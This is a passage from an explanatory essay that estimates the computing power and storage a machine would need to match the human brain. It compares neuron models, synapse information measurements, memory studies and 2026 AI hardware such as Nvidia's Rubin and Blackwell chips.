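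The roadmap projected that supercomputers would be fast enough to emulate a brain at the level of spiking neurons in 2019 and at the level of metabolism in 2044, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants expected the necessary level to lie between those two, which differ by seven orders of magnitude in the computing power they require. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts still disagree about whether an emulation needs to model only neurons or individual molecules as well.

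Building a task-equivalent machine does not require settling that question, because the machine needs to reproduce only what affects performance. Researchers have tested how much detail this takes by checking whether simple models can predict when a real neuron will fire. Richard Naud and Wulfram Gerstner reviewed experiments on cells kept alive in a dish. Simple models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex, and 60% to 100% of those in a fast-firing type of inhibitory cell.

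Those results seem to support the simple models, but the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body. In a living brain, most signals arrive on the dendrites, which can produce electrical spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from freely behaving rats, the dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell bodies.

### A deep network for one neuron

The best-known evidence for a much higher requirement comes from a study by David Beniaguev and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2019 and published in *Neuron* in 2021. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal neuron and trained artificial networks to predict the model's output millisecond by millisecond. The network they needed had seven layers with 128 channels each. It predicted the spikes almost perfectly and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage.

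The number of operations can be calculated from the network's size. Its first layer maps 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps to 128 channels, which requires 1,278 × 35 × 128, or about 5.7 million, multiplications and as many additions. The other six layers require 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or about 3.4 million, of each. Rounding the total up to 10 million of each gives 20 million operations. Repeating them a thousand times a second requires 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, that is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

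Beniaguev and colleagues traced most of the complexity to the NMDA receptor, which responds to the local voltage as well as to the arriving chemical and has a long-lasting effect. When they removed these properties from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to match it.

This is serious evidence that a neuron can be more complicated than a weighted sum, but it only weakly supports 10²¹. The seven-layer network was enough to imitate the cell, but Beniaguev and colleagues thought a much smaller one might be too. Aaron Spieler and colleagues later found a smaller model, the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, which has slowly fading internal memories. It matched the same cell with fewer than ten thousand adjustable numbers, while the original network had millions.

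Imitating a neuron precisely may also take far more computation than the neuron's function requires. Predicting a hurricane can take a supercomputer, even though the hurricane couldn't do the supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test: teaching a single living neuron a task such as classifying handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher estimates. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that it would work.

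Earlier, simpler models of dendrites had also done fairly well. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network to explain 94% of the variation in the output of a detailed model neuron, compared with 82% for a single layer. In 2018 Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of a different model neuron with over 90% accuracy by adding up its inputs and applying one nonlinear function, whose output isn't proportional to its input. These studies used different cells and different kinds of input from Beniaguev's, so the scores are not directly comparable.

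There is also a general argument that dendrites cannot add much to the number of operations required. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of the AI company Anthropic, noted that dendrites branch like a tree, so they can combine signals only where branches join. For example, suppose a neuron without dendrites adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a nonlinear function that takes 10 operations, for a total of 1,010. If ten dendritic branches each do this with 100 inputs, and the cell body does the same with their ten results, the total is 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total would be only about eleven times that of the neuron without dendrites.

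However, the argument assumes that the machine processes every input at every step. If it processes inputs only when spikes arrive, 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second require only about one addition per millisecond, while updating 100 dendritic branches every millisecond would take about a thousand operations. Carlsmith acknowledges that dendrites could raise his estimate a hundredfold or a thousandfold in this way, unless the program can also skip inactive branches.

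### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

The functional method avoids these questions by looking at what a piece of the brain achieves. Moravec applied it to the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which sends its output to the brain along about a million fibres. From his experience with robot vision, he estimated that detecting an edge or a movement takes about 100 calculations, and he assumed ten detections per fibre per second. The whole retina would then need 10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ calculations a second.

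The brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight, energy use or synapses. Scaling up gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second. But the retina does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it anticipates where a moving object will be and suppresses its output while the eye jumps from one point to another. It is also probably less plastic than the rest of the brain and has fewer feedback connections.

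Researchers have since trained artificial networks to predict the spikes that retinal cells send to the brain. A network that Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on salamander cells uses about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, and one that Eleanor Batty and colleagues trained on primate cells uses about 10⁸, compared with Moravec's figure of 1,000 per fibre. Scaling the newer networks up to the brain gives estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

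The estimate of FLOP/s per cell is unreliable, though, because most of the computation processes an image that all the cells share. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict one cell and only about 12% more to predict 2,500. Carlsmith got 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell by dividing the total by 2,500, and says he has no firm basis for choosing 2,500. No one had shown that networks this large were necessary, either.

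He applied the same approach to the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, performs roughly as well as people on a standard test and takes about 10⁹ operations per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For his middle estimate, he assumes that this kind of recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex, or between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain's neurons. He also multiplies the computation by 100 to account for aspects of human recognition that the network lacks, such as coping with unusual pictures. This gives 10¹² FLOP/s for that share of the brain, which scales up to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

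Other plausible guesses give anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. The share of the cortex is the hardest part to estimate, because the visual cortex does more than classify pictures. Santiago Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 neurons in the main visual area of monkeys, and the picture on view explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of them. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. He gives the result little weight, but notes that getting far above 10¹⁷ would take fairly extreme assumptions.

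### Energy and the cost of erasing a bit

The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, a physical law under which erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

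An ordinary eight-bit operation takes in two eight-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least eight bits. A computer with the brain's energy supply could therefore perform at most about 9 × 10²⁰ such operations a second. Existing digital multiplier designs also erase bits at intermediate steps, about 512 for an eight-bit multiplication, which would lower the maximum to about 10¹⁹.

These limits apply to ordinary digital arithmetic, and the brain may not work that way. In principle, a computer can do any calculation while erasing very few bits, if every step is reversible. For example, factoring the product of two primes need not erase any information, yet it can take an enormous number of operations. Turning the energy limit into a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that one operation is enough to replace whatever the brain does each time it erases a bit.

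Several physicists told Carlsmith that this was a safe assumption, and the best reason is that brain cells use far more energy than the physical minimum. A spike in the cortex releases 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times kT. Even one molecule of ATP, which supplies energy to cells, releases about 25 times kT. Christiano was confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do anything as useful as one floating-point operation. Since the brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ of them a second, its work would take less than 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That argument depends on a judgement about how efficient living tissue is, and doesn't need Landauer's principle.

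### Comparing the brain's communication with a computer's

A well-designed machine should have communication and arithmetic capacity in reasonable proportion, because too much of either is wasted. The communication method therefore estimates how much data the brain moves, then how much arithmetic a computer with similar communication capacity can do.

Christiano estimated that each spike carries about 10 bits. On that basis, the brain sends about 10⁹ bytes a second over long distances and 10¹¹ between nearby neurons. The V100 can exchange 3 × 10¹¹ bytes a second with other chips and 10¹² with its own memory. Both rates are higher than the brain's, so perhaps the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is at least as much arithmetic as the brain does.

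The answer changes if the comparison includes storage. At one byte per synapse, matching the brain's storage would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The method gives no reason to prefer one comparison to the other.

AI Impacts (2015) used a standard test of how fast a computer can follow links through a large random network. It counted each spike that reaches a synapse as one link followed, and estimated that the brain follows 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links a second. It then multiplied this by the ratio of FLOP/s to links followed per second in a small number of supercomputers, which gave about 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. AI Impacts had not investigated whether the ratio would be similar in brains, and there is little reason to expect it, because engineers have changed the balance between arithmetic and communication in computers,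 and evolution worked under different constraints. Carlsmith did not check either estimate closely and gives them little weight.

### Carlsmith's conclusion and the case for less

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that these tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. Neither number is a minimum. Even if 10¹⁵ is enough, a more efficient program might need only 10¹², and the methods behind these estimates give almost no information about how likely that is.

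He based the lower number mainly on the mechanistic method and the upper one mainly on the physicists' arguments about energy. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies brain-like AI, considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound for a machine with human-level general intelligence. Byrnes starts from the same count of spikes reaching synapses, but lowers the top of the range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁴ a second and allows about one operation per spike.

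Byrnes thinks even this is generous, because a program need not copy the brain neuron by neuron. Neurons are so slow that the brain can take only a few steps in sequence when it has to act quickly, but a computer doesn't have that limit. The cortex also contains repeated groups of about 100 closely connected neurons. If each group does one job, a programmer could write code for that job instead of simulating the neurons. Byrnes also guesses that two runs of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, achieve about as much as the brain's language areas do in 0.3 seconds, with about a tenth of the operations.

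Whether the brain uses more operations than GPT-3 for language depends on the estimate of the brain's speed. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and performs about two operations per weight in each run, so two runs take about 7 × 10¹¹ operations. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second and a tenth of them serve language, 0.3 seconds of language takes 3 × 10¹² operations. If it performs 10¹³ a second, the same 0.3 seconds takes 3 × 10¹¹, fewer than GPT-3 uses. There is also no agreed way to tell whether the brain and GPT-3 have done the same amount of thinking.

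A second difficulty is that a chip may not reach its rated speed on brain-like work. Byrnes noted that a gaming graphics card, the RTX 4090, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, close to his upper bound. But such cards reach their top speeds when multiplying dense tables of numbers, and a table of the brain's connections would be mostly zeros. If one entry in ten stood for a real synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would need 10¹⁵ entries, and updating them all 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ operations per second. This objection matters for a machine that copies the brain's circuits, but much less for Byrnes's main claim that a good program would not copy them.

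### Comparison with a 2026 chip

Nvidia rates its Rubin processor, an AI chip announced for 2026, at 50 petaFLOP/s (5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second) for running networks with four-bit numbers. On paper, one chip offers 500 times Byrnes's upper bound. It also offers 50 times the amount Carlsmith thought was probably enough, and half of the 10¹⁷ at the top of his mechanistic range. Matching the 2 × 10²¹ implied by Beniaguev's seven-layer networks would take 40,000 chips.

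Four bits can represent only 16 values, but Bartol and colleagues found about 26 distinguishable synapse strengths, which correspond to 4.7 bits. Carlsmith thought eight-bit numbers adequate, but a Rubin chip is slower with those than with four-bit numbers. Brain-like networks also tend to leave arithmetic units idle. The human-scale simulation on LineShine ran at about 1% of its nodes' peak speed. At that rate, a Rubin chip would deliver 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, half of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks in simulating mammal-sized brains, ahead of processing power.

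## How much a brain-equivalent machine must store

Estimates of how much information a human brain holds range from about a hundred megabytes to tens of terabytes. The low estimates come from testing what people remember, and the high ones from measuring synapses. The contents of a brain would fit on a phone if the low estimates are right, but a machine might need hundreds of AI chips just to hold its weights if the high ones are.

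The range was almost as wide in 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing reported estimates of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits for the brain, or about 1 gigabyte to 125 terabytes, and leaned towards the lower ones. He thought the brain used most of its storage for visual impressions and very little for the higher kinds of thinking. In his imitation game, a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He wrote that he would be surprised if success took more than 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, which was half his figure for the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

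Turing expected computers with about 125 megabytes of storage to play the imitation game well by about 2000. Home computers had that much memory by then, but nobody had written a program that could do it. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that questioners picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but the weights of its older GPT-3 fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, 2,800 times Turing's figure. Language models store a great deal of knowledge that the game does not require, so 125 megabytes may still be enough for a program that nobody has thought of.

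### Bits per synapse

Many synapses sit on spines, small bulbs that stick out from a dendrite, and a larger bulb generally means a stronger synapse. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used this relationship to estimate how precisely a brain sets the strength of its synapses. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre and contained 449 synapses.

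Occasionally one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same spikes and belong to the same receiving cell, so if experience sets a synapse's strength, the two should end up the same size. Any difference between them indicates how imprecise the process is. In 17 such pairs from three rats, the bulbs on the dendrite where the synapses form were nearly the same size, with a typical variation of 8.3% around the pair's average. When one axon made synapses on two different dendrites, the bulbs were no more alike than bulbs chosen at random.

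The largest bulb was about 60 times the size of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues counted two sizes as distinguishable if an ideal observer would classify a bulb correctly 69% of the time, a conventional threshold. With 8.3% variation, neighbouring sizes must differ by a factor of about 1.17. The number of distinguishable sizes in a 60-fold range is therefore log 60 / log 1.17, or about 26. Since 2⁴·⁷ is about 26, each synapse can store 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold matters little.

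The method of counting matters more. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, sorted the bulbs from the same block into bins, each no wider than the typical difference within a pair, and got 24 bins. A synapse would carry 4.59 bits if all 24 sizes were equally common, but some are more common than others, which lowers the figure to 4.1. The newer method is less sensitive to extreme cases. Adding a single very large bulb from an older dataset raises the original count from 26 to 39, but the new one only from 24 to 25. The count of 24 still has a standard error of 5.4, because the bin width depends on just ten pairs.

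Synapses in a neighbouring area, the dentate gyrus, seem to hold less. *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses* (Bromer, Bartol and colleagues, 2018) reported 2.7 bits per synapse in rats, and 3.7 bits half an hour after the incoming fibres were stimulated to strengthen the synapses. The evidence for these figures is weaker, because they come from only 10 and 8 pairs of synapses. In the unstimulated tissue, paired synapses also differed in size as much as synapses chosen at random, so their shared history may not have set their sizes with any precision. *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2022) used the newer method and reported 2 bits before stimulation and 3 after.

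A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses of 4.7 bits each would hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 59 terabytes. The other measurements give similar totals.

| Rat tissue | Distinct sizes | Bits per synapse | Total for 10¹⁴ synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal area CA1 (Bartol and colleagues) | 26 | 4.7 | 59 terabytes |
| The same tissue, newer method (Samavat and colleagues) | 24 | 4.1 to 4.6 | 51 to 57 terabytes |
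| Dentate gyrus (Bromer and colleagues) | 6.5 | 2.7 | 34 terabytes |
| Dentate gyrus after stimulation (Bromer and colleagues) | 12.9 | 3.7 | 46 terabytes |

With 10¹⁵ synapses, every total is ten times larger. The totals are also extrapolated from a tiny sample of rat hippocampus to every synapse in the human brain. Bartol and colleagues called for measurements in other regions, though they noted that a study of mouse cortex had also found paired bulbs of similar size. They regard 4.7 bits as a minimum, because errors in tracing the images would make synapses look less precise than they are.

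A machine that copies a brain also has to record where each synapse leads. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) sets out three ways to describe a human synapse. The simplest records which neurons and which of their endings it joins, the second adds its position, and the third adds the size of the endings. By Zador's count, identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes 37 bits, so storing a synapse's target and its 4.7-bit strength takes about 42 bits, or 520 terabytes for the whole brain. If each synapse could lead to only one of 10,000 nearby neurons, identifying the target would take about 13 bits, and the total would fall to about 225 terabytes.

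Brains also grow and remove synapses, so they can store information in their wiring. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (2014) treats this as a separate kind of memory. A new synapse that could form on any of 1,000 targets can record up to 10 bits by its location, regardless of its strength.

### What people can show they remember

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated memory from people's test performance rather than from their synapses. He used experiments in which people read text or looked at pictures and later took memory tests, whose scores can be converted into bits. Someone who can reliably pick the picture they saw out of two has kept about one bit about it, while picking it out of 1,024 requires about ten.

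Landauer found that people retained only one or two bits for each second of study. At one bit a second, a person awake 16 hours a day for 70 years would accumulate about 1.5 × 10⁹ bits. Landauer also made one estimate that allowed for forgetting and another based on how much people must know to perform as they do. All the results were around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, the same storage Turing guessed a machine would need to play the imitation game.

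In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister found that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second in tasks as different as typing and playing video games. A fast typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Before solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, an expert memorises which of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements it is in. That takes 65 bits, and doing it in five and a half seconds requires about 12 bits a second. At 10 bits a second, someone who absorbed information day and night for 100 years and forgot nothing would store about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 4 gigabytes.

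Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, started from a language model instead. He guessed that GPT-3 would compress to 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that it would still contain about 100 times as much knowledge of things like grammar, vocabulary, celebrities and insects as any person has. A person's knowledge of these things would then take up about 1 gigabyte. He assumed that this knowledge occupies a tenth of the cortex, which gives 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex. As a check, he noted that storing 10 gigabytes over 25 years would mean storing 100 bits a second, which seemed rather high to him.

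In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people with exceptional memories. Kim Peek, for example, reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which Byrnes thought would take about 3 gigabytes when compressed. Three gigabytes is more than twenty times Landauer's figure. Taking in that much at 10 bits a second would require 76 years without a break, and Peek died at 58. Either the accounts are exaggerated, the books can be compressed further than Byrnes assumed, or Peek absorbed text much faster than Zheng and Meister's subjects.

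### Why the two methods disagree

At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses could hold about 470,000 times Landauer's estimate of a billion bits, and about 15,000 times the lifetime total at Zheng and Meister's rate. Redundancy probably explains part of the gap. Synapses are unreliable and neurons die, so a brain that stored each fact in only one place would soon lose it.

A brain may also need many copies of the same information because its synapses compute as well as store. An artificial vision network can learn one small set of weights for detecting edges and apply it everywhere in an image. Byrnes points out that the brain's main visual area cannot share weights this way. It has hundreds of thousands of small patches, and each handles its own part of the view and probably has to learn edge detection separately. This explains a lot of duplication in visual cortex, but Byrnes estimates that visual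 cortex is only 18% of the whole cortex, and he has no equally simple explanation for the rest. He suggests that if one piece of knowledge is used in a thousand different calculations, the brain might need a thousand synapses for it.

The memory tests, which use words or pictures, also miss much of what people learn, such as how to recognise a friend's walk or catch a ball. The rate of 10 bits a second doesn't limit how much the brain can learn from the senses either. Vision scientists have estimated that the human eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, which comes to about 6 × 10¹⁵ bits over 30 years of waking life. That is more than ten times what the synapses could hold, so the brain could fill them from experience, even if a person could never report most of the contents.

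Skills may not need so much storage. Byrnes argues that programs already recognise speech, outline objects in images and control robots at least decently, and that each would compress to less than a gigabyte. That argument was stronger for speech than for movement, because robots in 2023 were still far clumsier than people.

The rest of the gap is the difference between what a synapse can hold and what the brain can retrieve from it. The 4.7 bits are what an observer could read with an electron microscope. The brain reads its synapses through spikes, and a synapse often fails to release its neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. If it releases on half of the spikes, Bartol and colleagues calculate that averaging must cover 145 spikes to reduce the variability caused by these failures to 8.3%, which takes more than two minutes at one spike a second. If it releases on a tenth of them, averaging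 must cover about 1,300 spikes, which takes 22 minutes. People recall things much faster than that, so the brain presumably combines many imprecise synapses instead of reading each one accurately.

Networks that recall whole patterns also lose capacity because the memories interfere with one another. In a standard model by the physicist John Hopfield, every neuron connects to every other, and each stored pattern slightly changes all the weights. A network of 1,000 neurons can hold about 140 random patterns of 1,000 bits before recall breaks down. That is 140,000 bits in about a million connections, or about 0.14 bits per connection, even though each weight can take many more than two values.

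This model is far simpler than a brain, and theorists have no agreed way to do the same calculation for a realistic model. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* also distinguishes between what an ideal observer could read and what a network can safely retrieve. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) states that there was still no framework for measuring the information in a network's connections, as opposed to its spikes, and derives one for networks similar to Hopfield's.

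Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because their brains have far more hardware than the facts require. If he was right, a machine with only 125 megabytes of storage might hold everything a person remembers but be unable to use it as a person does.

### Cannell and Byrnes on how many weights a machine needs

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI hardware, thinks a brain-like machine would need tens of terabytes of weights. According to Byrnes, Cannell estimates that training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 GPUs, the chips most AI systems run on, and that they would be needed for their memory rather than their arithmetic. A thousand GPUs with 80 gigabytes each would hold 80 terabytes. Byrnes thinks a single gaming GPU would probably be enough to run such an AI once somebody had worked out the right design.

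Cannell accepts that the brain's useful information may be much smaller than its physical store, but he objects that a compact store takes more arithmetic to use. The LineShine program, for example, did extra arithmetic because it recalculated synapses instead of storing them. Cannell thinks the brain saves arithmetic by having a huge number of synapses, few of which are active at once, whereas a language model stores its knowledge in fewer weights and uses a larger share of them for every word.

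Byrnes agrees that, up to a point, a machine can use more memory to do less arithmetic, or more arithmetic to use less memory. He doubts that a computer from 1982 with 16 megabytes of memory could match a person, partly because it would be too slow to recalculate what it had no room to store. But he argues that if the brain used extra synapses to save arithmetic, it should need far less arithmetic than GPT-3 for a similar amount of thinking, whereas he estimates that it needs about ten times more.

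A lower estimate of the brain's speed would eliminate that difference. Still, a tenth of the brain's synapses would be 10¹³, or 57 times the number of weights in GPT-3. If the extra synapses all served to save arithmetic, the saving should be much easier to see.

Cannell also finds it implausible that GPT-3 knows 100 times as much as a person, since people are more capable. Byrnes answers that people are more capable because they can work out how to do things they have never done, which depends more on how the brain learns and what it is trying to achieve than on how much it has stored. Later progress in language models supports Byrnes on this point. They have become much better at unfamiliar problems, and much of the improvement has come from new training methods, not only from more weights.

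An argument about learning gave Byrnes the most pause. He admitted in 2024 that he had confused the amount of useful information a system has stored with the amount it could store. A language model with 100 billion weights that has trained on a single word has stored almost nothing useful, despite its enormous capacity. Yet the spare capacity helps it learn. Byrnes now pictures the cortex as holding a small model of the world that it acts on, plus a vast number of unlikely hypotheses that it tracks in case evidence for one of them builds up. This would explain why engineers often get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. A machine might therefore need an amount of storage closer to Cannell's estimate while it learns, and closer to Byrnes's afterwards.

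### Comparison with the open-weight models of 2026

The largest language models that anyone can download provide a rough test. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about a trillion weights. At four bits each, slightly less than Bartol's figure for a synapse, the weights take up about 500 gigabytes.

| | Storage |
|---|---|
| What people remember, by Landauer's estimate | 0.125 gigabytes |
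| 100 years at Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second | 4 gigabytes |
| Byrnes's limit for the brain's knowledge, as corrected in 2024 | 100 gigabytes |
| Kimi K2.5 at four bits per weight | 500 gigabytes |
| 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits | 59,000 gigabytes |
| 10¹⁴ synapses, including 37 bits each for the target | 520,000 gigabytes |

Kimi K2.5 is five times larger than Byrnes's corrected limit and more than 100 times smaller than the physical store. Models of this size can write software, translate between dozens of languages and answer questions in most academic subjects, so a machine can do much written work with about a hundredth of the brain's synaptic storage. The comparison does not show how much storage a machine would need to do everything people do, including skilled movement and learning on the job for years. It also leaves out the leading closed models, whose developers do not publish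 their sizes.

Byrnes's gaming card, the RTX 4090, has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for his original estimate of 10 gigabytes but not his corrected estimate of 100. Whatever didn't fit would have to go in the computer's slower main memory. Byrnes says the correction hardly affects his overall view because he had already allowed for errors of that size.

### Working state and new memories

A running machine has to store its current working state as well as its weights. In a simulation of individual neurons, this state includes each cell's voltage and some record of its recent activity. At four numbers per neuron and four bytes per number, the state of 86 billion neurons takes up about 1.4 terabytes, a small addition to 59 terabytes of weights.

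For a more compact machine, the working state could be larger than the weights. Byrnes thinks the working state would be small because the cortex has only about 20 billion neurons. But even one byte per neuron would take 20 gigabytes, twice his original estimate for all the knowledge stored in a brain. His view is more plausible if the program does not track individual neurons, and he expects people to write it that way.

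Language models also have a working state, a set of numbers stored for each token so that the model can refer back to earlier text. In DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, these take about 70 kilobytes per token. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day gets through about 11 million words a year, or roughly 15 million tokens. Storing that year in the model's working state would take about a terabyte, while storing the same words as plain text would take about 66 megabytes. A machine could therefore use much less storage to remember events by keeping text notes, provided it can find and reread the right ones. Notes are less useful for skills, which people mostly acquire by practice rather than by looking up instructions.

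New memories add very little information. Even at 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day, a person would take in only about 26 megabytes a year. A machine needs more storage than that to change its weights. A single experience may call for a change much smaller than the 17% step between two distinguishable synapse sizes, and a machine that rounded every weight to one of 26 values would lose it. The machine therefore needs either finer weights or a separate record where small changes can accumulate. One extra byte per synapse for that record would take 100 terabytes, more than the synaptic strengths themselves.

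AI models also need more memory to learn than to run. A common method for training large networks stores about 16 bytes for each weight, including a precise copy of the weight, the latest correction and two running averages of earlier corrections. A trillion-weight model that runs in half a terabyte would need about 16 terabytes to keep learning this way, and a network with 10¹⁴ weights would need about 1,600 terabytes.

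New memories can also overwrite old ones, and this happens automatically in synapses that can take only a few strengths. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008) found that such synapses do not necessarily store less than ones with unlimited, continuous strengths, as long as each neuron has fewer than a critical number of them. That number is comparable to the number in real brains. Brains may also have to make room for what they learn. When Bromer and colleagues strengthened synapses in the dentate gyrus, some bulbs grew and others shrank, but the total area of synapses along each stretch of dendrite stayed the same. A machine's builders can also install more memory.

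The machine might not need all of that memory most of the time. Byrnes guesses that updating unlikely hypotheses accounts for less than 1% of the brain's activity at synapses, and that a machine could do the rest with a much smaller, compressed copy of its beliefs. The full store could then be kept in slower memory, as long as the machine could reach it quickly enough when it needed to learn.

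## Moving data, and why brains and computers are built differently

An ordinary computer often takes longer to fetch stored weights than to do arithmetic with them. A brain mostly avoids this fetching, because each synapse stores its own strength and applies it locally when a spike arrives.

Computers have kept memory and processor apart since the 1940s, a design often named after the mathematician John von Neumann. The processor fetches data from memory, works on it and writes back the result. The separation lets one processor run any program. It also lets factories make memory and processors by different methods, so that memory holds as many bits as possible and processors switch as fast as possible. The drawback is that all the data must pass through the wires between memory and processor.

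An arithmetic unit on a chip can do about a billion operations a second, so giving every weight its own unit would be wasteful. Engineers instead share each unit among a huge number of weights, which are stored in memory until they are needed. A synapse serves only its own connection and receives roughly one spike a second or fewer. The brain therefore needs around 10¹⁴ of these slow parts, far more than the number of fast arithmetic units on a chip.

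The brain still has to move spikes, and one spike may travel along an axon to thousands of synapses. But a computer that copied the brain would have to move the weights as well.

### The memory wall

In 1990 John Ousterhout warned that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with processor speed. Five years later William Wulf and Sally McKee named the problem the "memory wall". *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) retells their argument. A processor that finds 80% of its data in its cache, a small, fast memory on the processor itself, has to fetch the other 20% from main memory, which is one item in every five. If a fetch takes longer than the processor needs to work through five items, memory limits the speed, and a faster processor would finish no sooner.

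Gholami and colleagues measured how the peak speeds of server hardware had changed over 20 years.

| | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3.0 times | 60,000 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 100 times |
| Interconnect | 1.4 times | 30 times |

Arithmetic speed therefore grew about 600 times as much as memory bandwidth. Some of the growth in arithmetic speed came from using less precise numbers. Gholami and colleagues credit the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with more than a tenfold gain in speed. The same switch only doubles how many numbers the memory can deliver per second, because each number is half the size.

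The gap looks smaller in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which found that arithmetic speed doubles about every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth about every 4.1 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows 1.8-fold in two years and memory bandwidth 1.4-fold.

Memory bandwidth has grown faster in the newest AI chips. Their high-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor on a piece of silicon that carries the wiring. According to course slides from Stanford University (2025), each stack has a connection 1,024 bits wide, and Nvidia's P100 chip of 2016 used four stacks to reach 720 gigabytes a second. Nvidia lists 3.35 terabytes a second for its H100 of 2022, 8 for the later Blackwell and 19.2 for Rubin, its 2026 chip. Bandwidth has risen 2.4-fold in each of the last two generations, and an average of about 1.9-fold every two years since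 2016.

Whether arithmetic speed is still growing faster than memory bandwidth depends on the number format. From Blackwell to Rubin, 16-bit arithmetic became about 1.8 times faster, less than the gain in bandwidth, but 8-bit arithmetic became 3.5 times faster. AI developers increasingly use the shorter formats, so for much of their work bandwidth is still falling further behind.

### How many chips a brain-sized network would need

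Suppose a network has 10¹⁴ synapses and stores each weight in one byte, which takes 100 terabytes. A Blackwell chip has 192 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second. It runs at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*.

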